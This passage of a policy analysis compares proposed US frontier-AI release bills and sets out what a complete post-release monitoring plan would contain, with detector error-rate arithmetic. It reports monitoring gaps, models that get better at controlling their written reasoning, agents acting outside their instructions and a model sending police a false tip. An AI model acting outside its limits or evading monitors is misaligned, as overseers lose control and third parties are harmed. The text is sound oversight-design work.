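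One provision looks like a licence requirement. It would bar a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model unless the developer has paid a fee and has a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The disclosure statement's required contents closely follow New York's. Developers would list the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but would not have to describe any model's risks or how the company will monitor them. The Under Secretary could not easily add a monitoring plan, because the federal bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe only the statement's "form and manner", while New York's statement must contain whatever information the state office requires. The federal bill does let the Under Secretary require additional information, by regulation, in the report that developers file after an outside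 assessment. A court would probably conclude that the drafters deliberately left that power out for the disclosure statement.

A company that operated without a statement would pay $10,000 a day, ten times New York's fine, and a court could also order it to comply. Any gap in a statement would be easy to fix; if Larkspur had left out an owner, it could correct the statement in an afternoon and keep operating its model without an official having examined it.

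The release report is a separate document, similar to the one the states require, and again no official has to check whether it is complete. But a developer that redacts the published version must send the Under Secretary the full text, and the penalty for an omission is up to $1 million for each day it continues. If Larkspur left out its risk assessments for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million.

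Federal officials could specify the contents of a monitoring plan through rules for the safety framework. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year. A framework must cover, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A regulation could require that part to name the signals the company watches, the levels that trigger action and the person in charge. Larkspur would then have to publish and follow the plan. But it would publish one framework for all its models, and could release a model without anyone having accepted the framework.

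### The verifier's plan

The FRONTIER Act does require one plan that an official must approve in advance, but a different company writes it. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private company that the Under Secretary licenses to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. To get its licence, the verifier submits a plan describing:

- the tests, measures and methods it will use to assess a developer's framework, governance, monitoring of risks and response to the risks it finds
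- how it will propose corrections and check that the developer carries them out
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- its subcontractors
- the qualifications of everyone doing the work

The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that "every element" of the plan is adequate, so a verifier that left out its method for assessing monitoring couldn't be licensed. Once licensed, the verifier would judge Larkspur's own monitoring plan and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary would never have to approve Larkspur's plan. Reviewing a handful of verifiers is much less work than reviewing every model, and a verifier with full access to the company could learn more than an official reading an application.

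But the assessments don't have to come before a release. Suppose Larkspur's verifier reports in January, and Larkspur releases a new model in March without changing its slow Monday plan. The next routine report may not arrive until July, though the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment sooner after a significant change. If the verifier decides its earlier approval no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

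Larkspur would also have some freedom to ignore the verifier. It would have 14 days after a report to describe the corrective action it has taken or plans to take, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. The FRONTIER Act penalizes a developer that doesn't respond, but no provision clearly penalizes one that responds and does too little. Officials could stop the model only if the danger were imminent.

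### Emergency orders

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as California law does. An empty monitoring plan wouldn't meet this test without evidence that the model was about to contribute to a catastrophe.

The Secretary could nevertheless require monitoring as a condition of allowing a suspended model to return. An order may depend on whether particular safeguards are in place, and it must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. If an order suspended Larkspur's model until someone checked flagged accounts every hour, Larkspur would know what it had to do to get the suspension lifted.

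A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. If Larkspur received an order on day 0, it could ask for a hearing by day 10, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order could follow by day 45 and last another 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

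These procedures would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when Commerce's directive gave no public criteria for restoring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill would also prevent any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue to stop such an action. Commerce might still argue that an order like the one against Anthropic rested on foreign intelligence concerns, which the bill doesn't clearly cover.

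The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The ban specifically covers requirements to obtain certification, registration or "other approval" for a release, so California could not respond to a weak federal law by creating its own application for frontier models. Supporters can reasonably argue that a company shouldn't need 50 approvals for one model, but the ban would also stop states from trying out a completeness requirement.

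### Default clearance in the American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and again before releasing a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to supply information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

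The NSA would have 30 days to finish its review and could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model.

Neither report explains whether the clock starts when the NSA receives a submission or only once the submission is complete. Suppose Larkspur provides its model on day 0 but leaves out its deployment plans, the NSA asks for them on day 10, and Larkspur sends them on day 50. With the extension, the NSA would have until day 60 if the clock started on receipt, but until day 110 (day 80 without the extension) if it started on completion. The Commerce Department would write regulations for the reviews and might settle the question in them.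 Officials might also argue that the government hasn't "failed" to finish a review if missing documents delayed it, but a reviewer shouldn't have to rely on that argument.

Monitoring isn't among the subjects MeriTalk lists, though Larkspur's description of how it will deploy a model could include how it will watch for misuse. The NSA could also recommend a monitoring plan, with named signals and trigger levels, and in most cases Larkspur would have to adopt it. Monitoring would then be a condition of release but not part of a complete submission, so Larkspur might not learn what the plan had to contain until near the end of the review.

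Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace a government review, and that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place. The FRONTIER Act relies on such organizations for most of its routine checks.

### The four bills side by side

| Bill | What the developer provides | Monitoring | Review clock | If officials miss the deadline | Power to stop a release |
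|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, 2024 | Notice and test findings | Not listed, but officials may request more material | 90 days from acceptance of the notice | Not addressed | Yes, after a review finds too little protection |
| Hawley, 2025 | Materials on request, including code, data and weights | Not listed, but officials could probably request it | None | Not applicable | Yes, while the developer is not complying |
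| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Company details on file; framework and release report on its website | In the framework, if regulations require it; a verifier assesses very large developers | None before release | Not applicable | Emergency order only |
| American AI Security Act, 2026 | Model access and information on training, tests and deployment | Not specified in press accounts | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | The developer may release the model | Yes, generally until it carries out the NSA's recommendations |

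Hawley's bill has the greatest power to punish a missing document but is the least clear about what a developer must send. A better bill could require Larkspur to file every item on a closed list, like the one in the FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement, before it releases a model.

Congress may have to start again, because bills that haven't passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible House vote on a combined package in December. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and it was still unclear at the start of December what they would do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

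### What an agency has the power to require

An agency can refuse an application only if a statute gives it the power to do so. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court had already required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims an unusual power of great economic and political importance. The power to require approval for every frontier model would very likely qualify.

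An Under Secretary would therefore have a weak legal basis for demanding monitoring plans under the FRONTIER Act's rule on the "form and manner" of a disclosure statement. Congress can avoid the problem by explicitly giving the agency power to require the plans. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may leave some matters to an agency's discretion, so Congress could list the main elements of a monitoring plan and let the agency add details by regulation. Larkspur could still challenge a particular detail, but it would be hard to argue that the agency had no power to require the plan.

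### Challenging a refusal in court

Even an agency with clear authority must give sensible reasons for its decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts overturn any that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". If a statute requires a plan to name a signal, a level and a person, and Larkspur's plan names all three, an official who calls it incomplete will have trouble defending that decision.

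Courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it made its decision, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Suppose an official rejects Larkspur's Monday plan as incomplete, and the agency's lawyers later argue that a weekly check is too slow. The lawyers may be right, but they are objecting to the plan's merits, which the official didn't do, so the court shouldn't uphold the refusal on that basis. This rule would help in disputes like Moderna's with FDA.

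Larkspur might have trouble getting into court. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows challenges only to final decisions, and an agency could argue that a refusal isn't final when the company can add a page and apply again. Larkspur would reply that it can't sell the model in the meantime. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court let a company challenge an official finding that its land contained protected waters, even though it could still have applied for a permit. That decision helps Larkspur, but the finding about the land settled more than a refusal over a missing page would, and no court has considered a refusal to accept an application for an AI model.

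A lawsuit can easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a developer that wins may gain little. A right to insist on a full review, which drug companies have at FDA, might help a developer more than a right to sue.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

A release law would also face a First Amendment challenge, because developers could argue that a model's code, weights or answers are speech. If a court agreed, requiring permission before release could be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties imposed after the speech.

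The leading case on the procedure for such permission concerns a film. Ronald Freedman showed it at a Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him for skipping the application. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the procedure left exhibitors waiting too long for a judge. It required three safeguards:

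- The censor has to go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law doesn't protect it.
- Any ban before the court decides can last only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.

If these rules applied to AI models, Larkspur might not need to submit an application before challenging the law. Freedman never applied, and the Court let him argue that the whole system was invalid. A developer that could easily have completed its application could therefore sue and get the requirement struck down.

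The argument that the rules should apply begins with court cases about encryption. In the 1990s, the government required Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the source code was speech and that the licensing system lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The ruling has little force as precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

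In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), however, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The government could similarly defend a review of hacking ability by arguing that it objects only to the ability of Larkspur's model to break into a hospital's computers, not to any idea in the model.

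These cases are an awkward fit for weights, because people can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Still, publishing weights lets other researchers study and adapt a model, so a company that publishes them has a better free-speech argument than one that offers only a paid chat service. The chat service would rely more on the argument that its answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot's output was speech, though she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. That ruling settles very little, because it came from a trial court at an early stage of the case.

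A national security justification would also help the government. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market. The Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, but upheld it because of the risk to users' data. That law targeted foreign control of one service, however, while a release law would require an American company to get permission before offering its own product.

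### How the bills would fare under *Freedman*

If a court applied *Freedman*, several of the proposals would be hard to defend. Hawley's bill sets no limit on how long officials may request materials, and it leaves the developer to bring its own court case. Under Romney's bill, a prohibited developer could ask for a second review, which might take 90 days, and then wait up to another 90 for the Commerce Secretary to decide an appeal. The bill did not require the government to go to court first.

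Default clearance could help the American AI Security Act survive a court challenge, even though it weakens reviewers, because officials can't suppress a model simply by failing to decide. But 60 days may still be too long. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before a case reached court. A judge might allow more time for a complicated model than for a film, though no court has decided how much.

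The FRONTIER Act has no routine review before release, so the argument would be about its emergency orders. The court must act quickly once an order is final, but until then no court could hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order, which might keep a model off the market for 45 days. The Act makes an exception for claims that the emergency powers themselves are unconstitutional. It is less clear whether Larkspur could use that exception to argue that a particular order violated its rights.

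A completeness check might survive a court challenge more easily than a review of a model's dangers. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in city parks, under which officials could refuse an incomplete application. The Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards, because the rules covered every kind of event and did not depend on what people planned to say. The rules also gave officials definite grounds for refusal, at most 28 days to decide, and a duty to explain a denial.

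Those conditions suit a short list of required elements. An official who checks whether Larkspur's monitoring plan names a signal, a level and a person has little chance to punish the company for a model's political opinions, far less than one who may reject any plan that seems "inadequate." The comparison with park permits is limited because a permit controls where and when an event takes place, while a refused application could keep a model from the public completely. The later merits review might also need stronger safeguards, even if the completeness check didn't.

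Requiring the plan raises a different free-speech question because it would make a company write something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require factual, uncontroversial information about a service in its advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The requirement would be easier to challenge if Larkspur had to explain which political statements it treats as misuse than if the plan covered attempted break-ins and thefts of weights, which is closer to factual safety information. A law that let Larkspur file the plan confidentially would also put less pressure on the company to adopt the government's views in public.

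## What a complete monitoring plan for a frontier model would contain

None of the laws and bills in the previous sections lists what a frontier model's monitoring plan must contain. A regulator that wanted to turn away incomplete plans would have to write the list itself, without an agreed standard to copy. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent agency. Practitioners agreed that monitoring was necessary but had no trusted guidelines for it, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

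In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) act outside their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for training and testing, so a regulator of released models could borrow from them but not adopt them unchanged. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guide and study how companies should keep logs of AI systems.

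The ten items in this table combine that work with what developers have disclosed about their own monitoring.

| Item | What a clerk can check | What an expert must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The plan lists every model version and access route, and the share of use that is monitored | Whether the unmonitored share is where the danger lies |
| Risks | Each severe risk in the pre-release assessment has a signal, or a reason for having none | Whether the signal would reveal the harm |
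| Data | The plan states what the developer records, for how long, and who can read it | Whether the records would be enough to investigate an incident, and whether they justify the intrusion |
| Detection | Each method has a catch rate and a false-flag rate, with the date and size of the test | Whether the test resembled real misuse |
| Thresholds | Each signal has a level and an action, and there is an action for when monitoring fails | Whether the levels are right |
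| Staff and authority | The plan gives reviewer numbers, response times, and a named person and deputy who can restrict or withdraw the model | Whether the staff can cope and the person is free to act |
| Incident reporting | The plan names recipients and deadlines, and says when each deadline starts | Whether the definition of an incident covers the serious cases |
| Re-testing | The plan lists the changes that trigger new tests | Whether a series of small changes could add up to a large one |
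| Firms building on the model | The contract terms on monitoring and notice are attached | Whether those firms can carry them out |
| Outside checks | The plan names the assessor, its access and its reporting dates | Whether the assessor is independent and competent |

Outsiders already run presence checks like these on what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on seven indicators of monitoring after release, such as a reward scheme for people who report flaws, a protocol for reporting misuse and a way for users to give feedback. A developer could do well on all seven and still miss most of the serious misuse of its model, so the expert's column matters just as much.

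Suppose Larkspur's hacking-capable model will handle 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 will be seriously harmful. Larkspur has to file its plan before release, so it would estimate these figures from the use of its previous model.

### Versions, access routes and risks

Larkspur sells the model through its own chat service, an interface for programmers and a cloud company's platform, and it also sells a smaller, cheaper version. Larkspur can read whole conversations in the chat service but may see almost nothing on the cloud platform. If Larkspur promises only to monitor "the model", that could mean the chat service alone. NIST's report on a May 2026 workshop stresses detailed records of the models, agents and outside suppliers that an organization uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A regulator could ask Larkspur for a similar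 inventory of the model's versions and the ways it sells them.

Even careful developers leave gaps in their monitoring. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the agents it uses internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed the calls that agents make to helper agents. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic goes unmonitored, yet one of its 2026 incidents started in tests where a key monitor wasn't running. For Larkspur, 0.1% would be 100,000 conversations a day, which could easily include all 10 harmful ones. A low percentage therefore provides little assurance until an expert has looked at which conversations Larkspur exempts and why.

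The list of risks is easier to check. If Larkspur's pre-release assessment found that the model could help with break-ins and with dangerous biology, and the plan covers only break-ins, a clerk can see the gap by comparing the two lists. If Larkspur has no workable signal for a risk, it should have to say so and explain why, as the FDA lets drug companies explain a departure from its rules on laboratory studies.

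Expert reviewers would then look for the habit of searching where data are easy to get, which participants in the NIST workshops called the streetlight effect. For example, Larkspur can easily count the requests its model refused, but those are only the failed attempts. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds, including monitoring of whether a system keeps working, whether it resists attack and misuse, and how it affects society at large. A release law concerned with catastrophes could focus on security and misuse and leave service outages to customers, who will notice them anyway.

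### Records and privacy

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information available after release into three kinds: how companies integrate and use the model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm or incidents result. Larkspur has most of the first kind and only part of the second. Much of the third will come from others, such as victims, police or security researchers. A plan that relies only on Larkspur's own logs would miss harm that happens after a conversation ends, so a complete plan needs a source for each kind of information.

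Larkspur then has to decide how long to keep its records. The October practices call for time-stamped, tamper-proof logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did. How long Larkspur needs to keep them depends on how late an incident comes to light. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder argues for keeping some logs longer because several of the year's incidents emerged only after months. He cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. His company works in this market, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. If Larkspur deleted unflagged conversations after 30 days, it would have nothing left to examine in a case like that.

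Keeping everything for 90 days would mean storing 9 billion conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Removing names doesn't fully protect the people involved. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of someone's activity can be enough to identify them. Developers can instead study use in aggregate, as Anthropic does with its tool Clio. Clio's developers acknowledge that there is a trade-off between privacy and detail, and that the tool can't determine for certain what a user intended. Larkspur might learn from aggregates that attempted break-ins are rising, but not which account to suspend.

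A reasonable compromise would be to keep ordinary conversations for a short period with very limited access, flagged ones for longer, and confirmed cases until the investigation ends. If an incident surfaced late, Larkspur would still lose any evidence that hadn't been flagged, and an expert would have to decide whether that loss is acceptable. National Law Review advises companies to work out how to preserve evidence while meeting their privacy duties before an incident happens, and a monitoring plan is a good place to do this.

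### How many reviewers a detector needs

Larkspur's detector catches 9 of the 10 harmful conversations each day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the roughly 100 million harmless ones, or about 100,000. Reviewers would receive about 100,009 flags a day, of which 9 would be real cases. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 16,700 hours a day, which would require roughly 2,080 people working eight-hour shifts.

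Cutting the false flags to 0.001% changes the picture, as long as the detector still catches 9 of the 10:

| | 0.1% false flags | 0.001% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught per day | 9 | 9 |
| False flags per day | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Review time per day | 16,700 hours | 168 hours |
| Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | 2,080 | 21 |

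The simplest way to reduce false flags is to make the detector stricter about what it flags, but it usually misses more real cases as a result. If the number caught fell to 6 a day, Larkspur would still need about 21 reviewers, but it would miss 4 harmful conversations a day instead of 1. The law should therefore require developers to report the catch rate and the false-flag rate from the same test at the same setting. Otherwise, a developer could quote the catch rate of a sensitive setting and the false-flag rate of a strict one.

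Larkspur could also add a second, more expensive AI model to screen the flags before people see them. Charnock and colleagues describe developers doing something similar, with cheap monitors for most traffic and stronger ones for riskier activity. If the second model discarded 99% of the false flags and one of the nine real ones, 21 people could handle the rest, but the system would catch 8 in 10. The rate that matters is the one for the whole chain, including the human reviewers, who may get careless after dismissing a hundred false alarms. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarizing and human-review stages of its monitoring.

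The false-flag rate also affects privacy, because every false flag sends an innocent person's conversation to a stranger. Larkspur's staff would read about 36 million such conversations a year with the first detector and about 365,000 with the second. Better detection probably reduces the intrusion more than any rule about who may open the files, though people could still object that monitoring is intrusive.

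A clerk can also check whether the plan has enough reviewers, which requires no judgment. The clerk multiplies the expected number of flags by the minutes per review to get the hours of work, then compares that with the number of reviewers in the plan. If Larkspur reported a false-flag rate of 0.1% and a team of 40, the two entries couldn't both be right unless most flags were going unread.

### Where the error rates come from

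Larkspur can measure its false-flag rate fairly easily, because reviewers soon learn that most flags are false. The catch rate is harder to measure, because nobody knows about the cases the detector missed. Reliable labels for real-world data are often late, expensive or unavailable, as Rao and colleagues note, so developers have to test detectors on examples they already know to be harmful.

A complete plan states how many examples a detector was tested on as well as the share it caught. If Larkspur tests its detector on 10 harmful conversations and it catches 9, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. Both tests give a catch rate of 90%, so a plan that omits the size of the test leaves out important information, and a clerk can flag the omission. An expert must judge whether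 200 conversations written by Larkspur's own staff resemble what criminals actually type.

Reading a random sample of conversations could still leave many harmful ones undetected. Suppose Larkspur's staff read 10,000 conversations chosen at random from one day and find nothing harmful. If the share of harmful conversations is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. Larkspur can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 3 in 10,000 conversations are harmful. With 100 million conversations a day, there could still be about 30,000 harmful ones daily.

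In the example there are only 10 harmful conversations a day, so a daily sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. If the number grew a hundredfold, to 1,000 a day, the sample would still contain none about nine days in ten. To show that the rate was no higher than 10 a day, Larkspur would need to sample about 30 million conversations and find no harmful ones. At 10,000 a day, that would take more than eight years. These estimates also depend on the readers recognizing a harmful conversation when they see one.

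Sampling works better when a developer knows where to look. If Larkspur had good reason to think that all the harmful conversations came from 1% of its traffic, a sample of 10,000 conversations from that part with no harmful ones would lower the upper bound from 30,000 harmful conversations a day to 300. The sample would reveal nothing about the other 99%, so the bound would not hold if the assumption were wrong. Random samples are still useful for finding common problems that no detector was built to find, but they can't show that very rare harms aren't happening, and an expert should reject a plan that uses them for that purpose.

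### Agents and their reasoning

An agent may spend hours on one task and take thousands of steps, so ten minutes is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to review its work. If each of the 1,009 flags took an hour, Larkspur would need 126 reviewers instead of 21. The plan also has to cover what agents do, not just what they write. The October practices recommend defining the limits of each agent's task and monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. They also recommend keeping the logs where agents can't alter them.

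Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. In METR tests cited by Charnock and colleagues, access to the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. But this advantage may not last. OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic found that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could make the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

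A good rule would require developers to report the catch rate with and without reasoning records, which are worth using even though they may get worse. If Larkspur's figures were 80% and 52%, the regulator would know how much protection would be lost if the next model's records were no longer useful. The plan could also specify how far the 80% figure can fall before new tests are required. An expert would still have to decide whether 52% is enough without the records.

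### Levels that trigger action

Participants in the NIST workshops wanted monitoring to include levels of deviation that trigger a review or correction, and one complained that the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. Larkspur's earlier plan set such a level at 200 flagged accounts. But with 100,000 false flags spread evenly over the day, each from a different account, Larkspur would pass that level in about three minutes, so it needs to count confirmed cases instead.

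Larkspur expects to confirm about 9 cases a day, but the daily number will vary by chance, so an alarm level just above the average would cause frequent false alarms. If the cases are independent of one another, the daily number would reach 12 by chance about one day in five, 15 about once in 24 days, and 20 about once in two and a half years. However, a higher alarm level would make Larkspur slower to notice a real increase. If the average doubled to 18, a level of 20 would have about a 35% chance of triggering an alarm on any one day and about a 95% chance within a week.

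An expert would have to decide whether a week is too long. For a model that might help someone disable a water system it probably is, and a single confirmed case might justify action. Larkspur's revised plan could therefore combine several levels:

- After one confirmed case, a reviewer suspends the account within an hour.
- After 20 confirmed cases in a day, the head of security restricts the model's hacking features to customers whose identity Larkspur has checked.
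- If the detector stops working for 30 minutes, Larkspur switches off those features until it works again.
- If there is credible evidence that the model is contributing to a catastrophe, the head of security withdraws it.

The third line is based on an idea in the October practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these call for shutdown policies that also cover monitors that have failed or been tampered with. Without this line, Larkspur could keep serving 100 million conversations a day unmonitored and still be following its plan.

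Larkspur would file these levels and the details of its detection methods confidentially, so that attackers couldn't use them. The regulator would have to protect the files at least as well as Larkspur does. If it couldn't, it should inspect them at Larkspur's offices instead.

### Staff, response times and authority

Twenty-one reviewers are enough only if nobody waits or rests. Over three shifts, seven are on duty at a time and can handle 42 flags an hour, which is also the average rate at 1,009 flags a day. There is no spare capacity, so a backlog from one busy hour might last for days. If reviewers work five days a week, Larkspur would need about 30 employees to keep 21 on duty every day, and about 2,900 employees with the less accurate detector, before allowing for holidays and illness. Larkspur should also have to say how it would cope if use doubled after release.

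Developers rarely publish response times, but OpenAI has done so for the system that monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, the system reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and severity level, and alerts staff to investigate. That may be too late if an agent can do serious damage in five minutes, and OpenAI hopes eventually to check some actions before they happen. For released models, Larkspur could let software suspend accounts automatically and have a person review each decision afterwards. Automatic suspensions would sometimes cut off innocent customers, so the plan should include a quick way to appeal.

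Containing an agent can also take more than switching off one machine. Participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that agents can reach many connected services, and ExecutiveGov lists revoking an agent's passwords and other credentials among the measures that need more attention. A plan for agents should identify who can revoke those credentials at any hour.

The plan must also name someone who can restrict or withdraw the model, and a deputy. A clerk can check that the names and telephone numbers are there, but an expert has to judge whether the head of security could withdraw Larkspur's most profitable product on a Sunday night without asking the chief executive. Competitive pressure came up repeatedly in the NIST workshops as a reason companies neglect oversight. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious or unresolved concerns from outside assessments go to the board or another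 oversight body. With the same arrangement, Larkspur's head of security could appeal to that body if the chief executive objected.

The plan should also set conditions for ending a withdrawal. Under the October practices, before a company restarts an agent, it should confirm that its monitors, logs and shutdown controls work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it. The document recording the decision should also state the remaining risk. These steps suit a released model too, and would stop a company from restoring a service simply because news coverage had declined.

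### Reporting incidents

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments from formal reports to an authority about particular incidents. A monitoring plan should cover both, but only formal reports need fixed deadlines.

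Most of those deadlines will come from the law. Larkspur has to say who decides that an incident has happened and when the deadline starts. It could, for example, treat an incident as discovered when a reviewer first confirms a flag, even if managers haven't yet agreed. That would prevent a slow internal debate from stretching a 72-hour deadline to two weeks. A clerk can check that the plan specifies a starting point, and an expert can judge whether it comes too late.

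The definition of an incident needs more care. The October practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They also cover near-misses, events that could reasonably have become incidents. If an outsider tricks the agent into the same actions, the practices treat them as instructed, so the event isn't a control incident. The TechRadar article objects that this leaves out many of the cases that hurt other companies. The distinction makes sense for studying why agents misbehave, but people harmed by a released model won't care who gave the instruction, so Larkspur should report both kinds of case.

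The practices also recommend telling the organizations whose systems an agent broke into, including those that weren't its final target. Larkspur's plan could include a short notification form with a contact person and a deadline, so that a hospital, for example, doesn't first learn of a break-in from the news.

### Changes that require new tests

Larkspur will change its model many times after release, and the regulator can't review a new plan each time. The plan should list the changes that Larkspur must not make without first repeating its tests. Obvious candidates are new weights, new tools that let the model act on its own, a new access route and weaker safeguards for some customers.

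Changes to the detector belong on the list too, because the 90% catch rate was measured on the old version. Anthropic has acknowledged occasionally updating its monitoring filters without evaluating how the changes affect their catch rate. A developer with fewer staff may well do the same.

Other changes happen without any decision by the developer. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for two statistical tests, one for whether the data have changed and one for whether performance has got worse. If the model became popular in Brazil, Larkspur's first test would pick up the increase in Portuguese. Only the second would show whether Larkspur's detector, which might never have been tested in Portuguese, worked as well in that language. Dolin and colleagues wrote about medical AI, where doctors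 eventually learn whether a diagnosis was right. Larkspur may never learn whether a suspicious conversation led to an attack, so it would rely more on test examples.

Monitoring may also reveal a risk that nobody assessed before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 10% on this point. The framework allows the company to decide to track a capability that presents a real risk of severe harm, but doesn't explicitly require a new analysis after a surprising discovery. The evaluation suggests that the developer should also study how any such discovery affects all the other risks. In Larkspur's plan, this requirement could be a single line with a deadline, which a clerk could check.

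It is still an open question how often a developer should re-test a model when nothing obvious has changed, and when it may stop. The second question matters because old models often stay in use long after newer ones have replaced them. Rao and colleagues raise both questions but don't answer them. Until they are answered, a regulator could require the developer to choose an interval and justify it, and let the expert object if it seems too long.

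### Firms that build on the model

A hospital that builds a medical assistant on Larkspur's model knows things Larkspur doesn't, such as whether a nurse acted on bad advice. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) therefore assigns the developer to monitor technical failures and changes in the product's behaviour, and the adopting organization to monitor safety in use. Each keeps its own data, so neither can see everything.

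Larkspur can't assume that its customers are doing their share of the monitoring. According to a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release, and the healthcare industry has much more experience with safety regulation than most of Larkspur's customers do.

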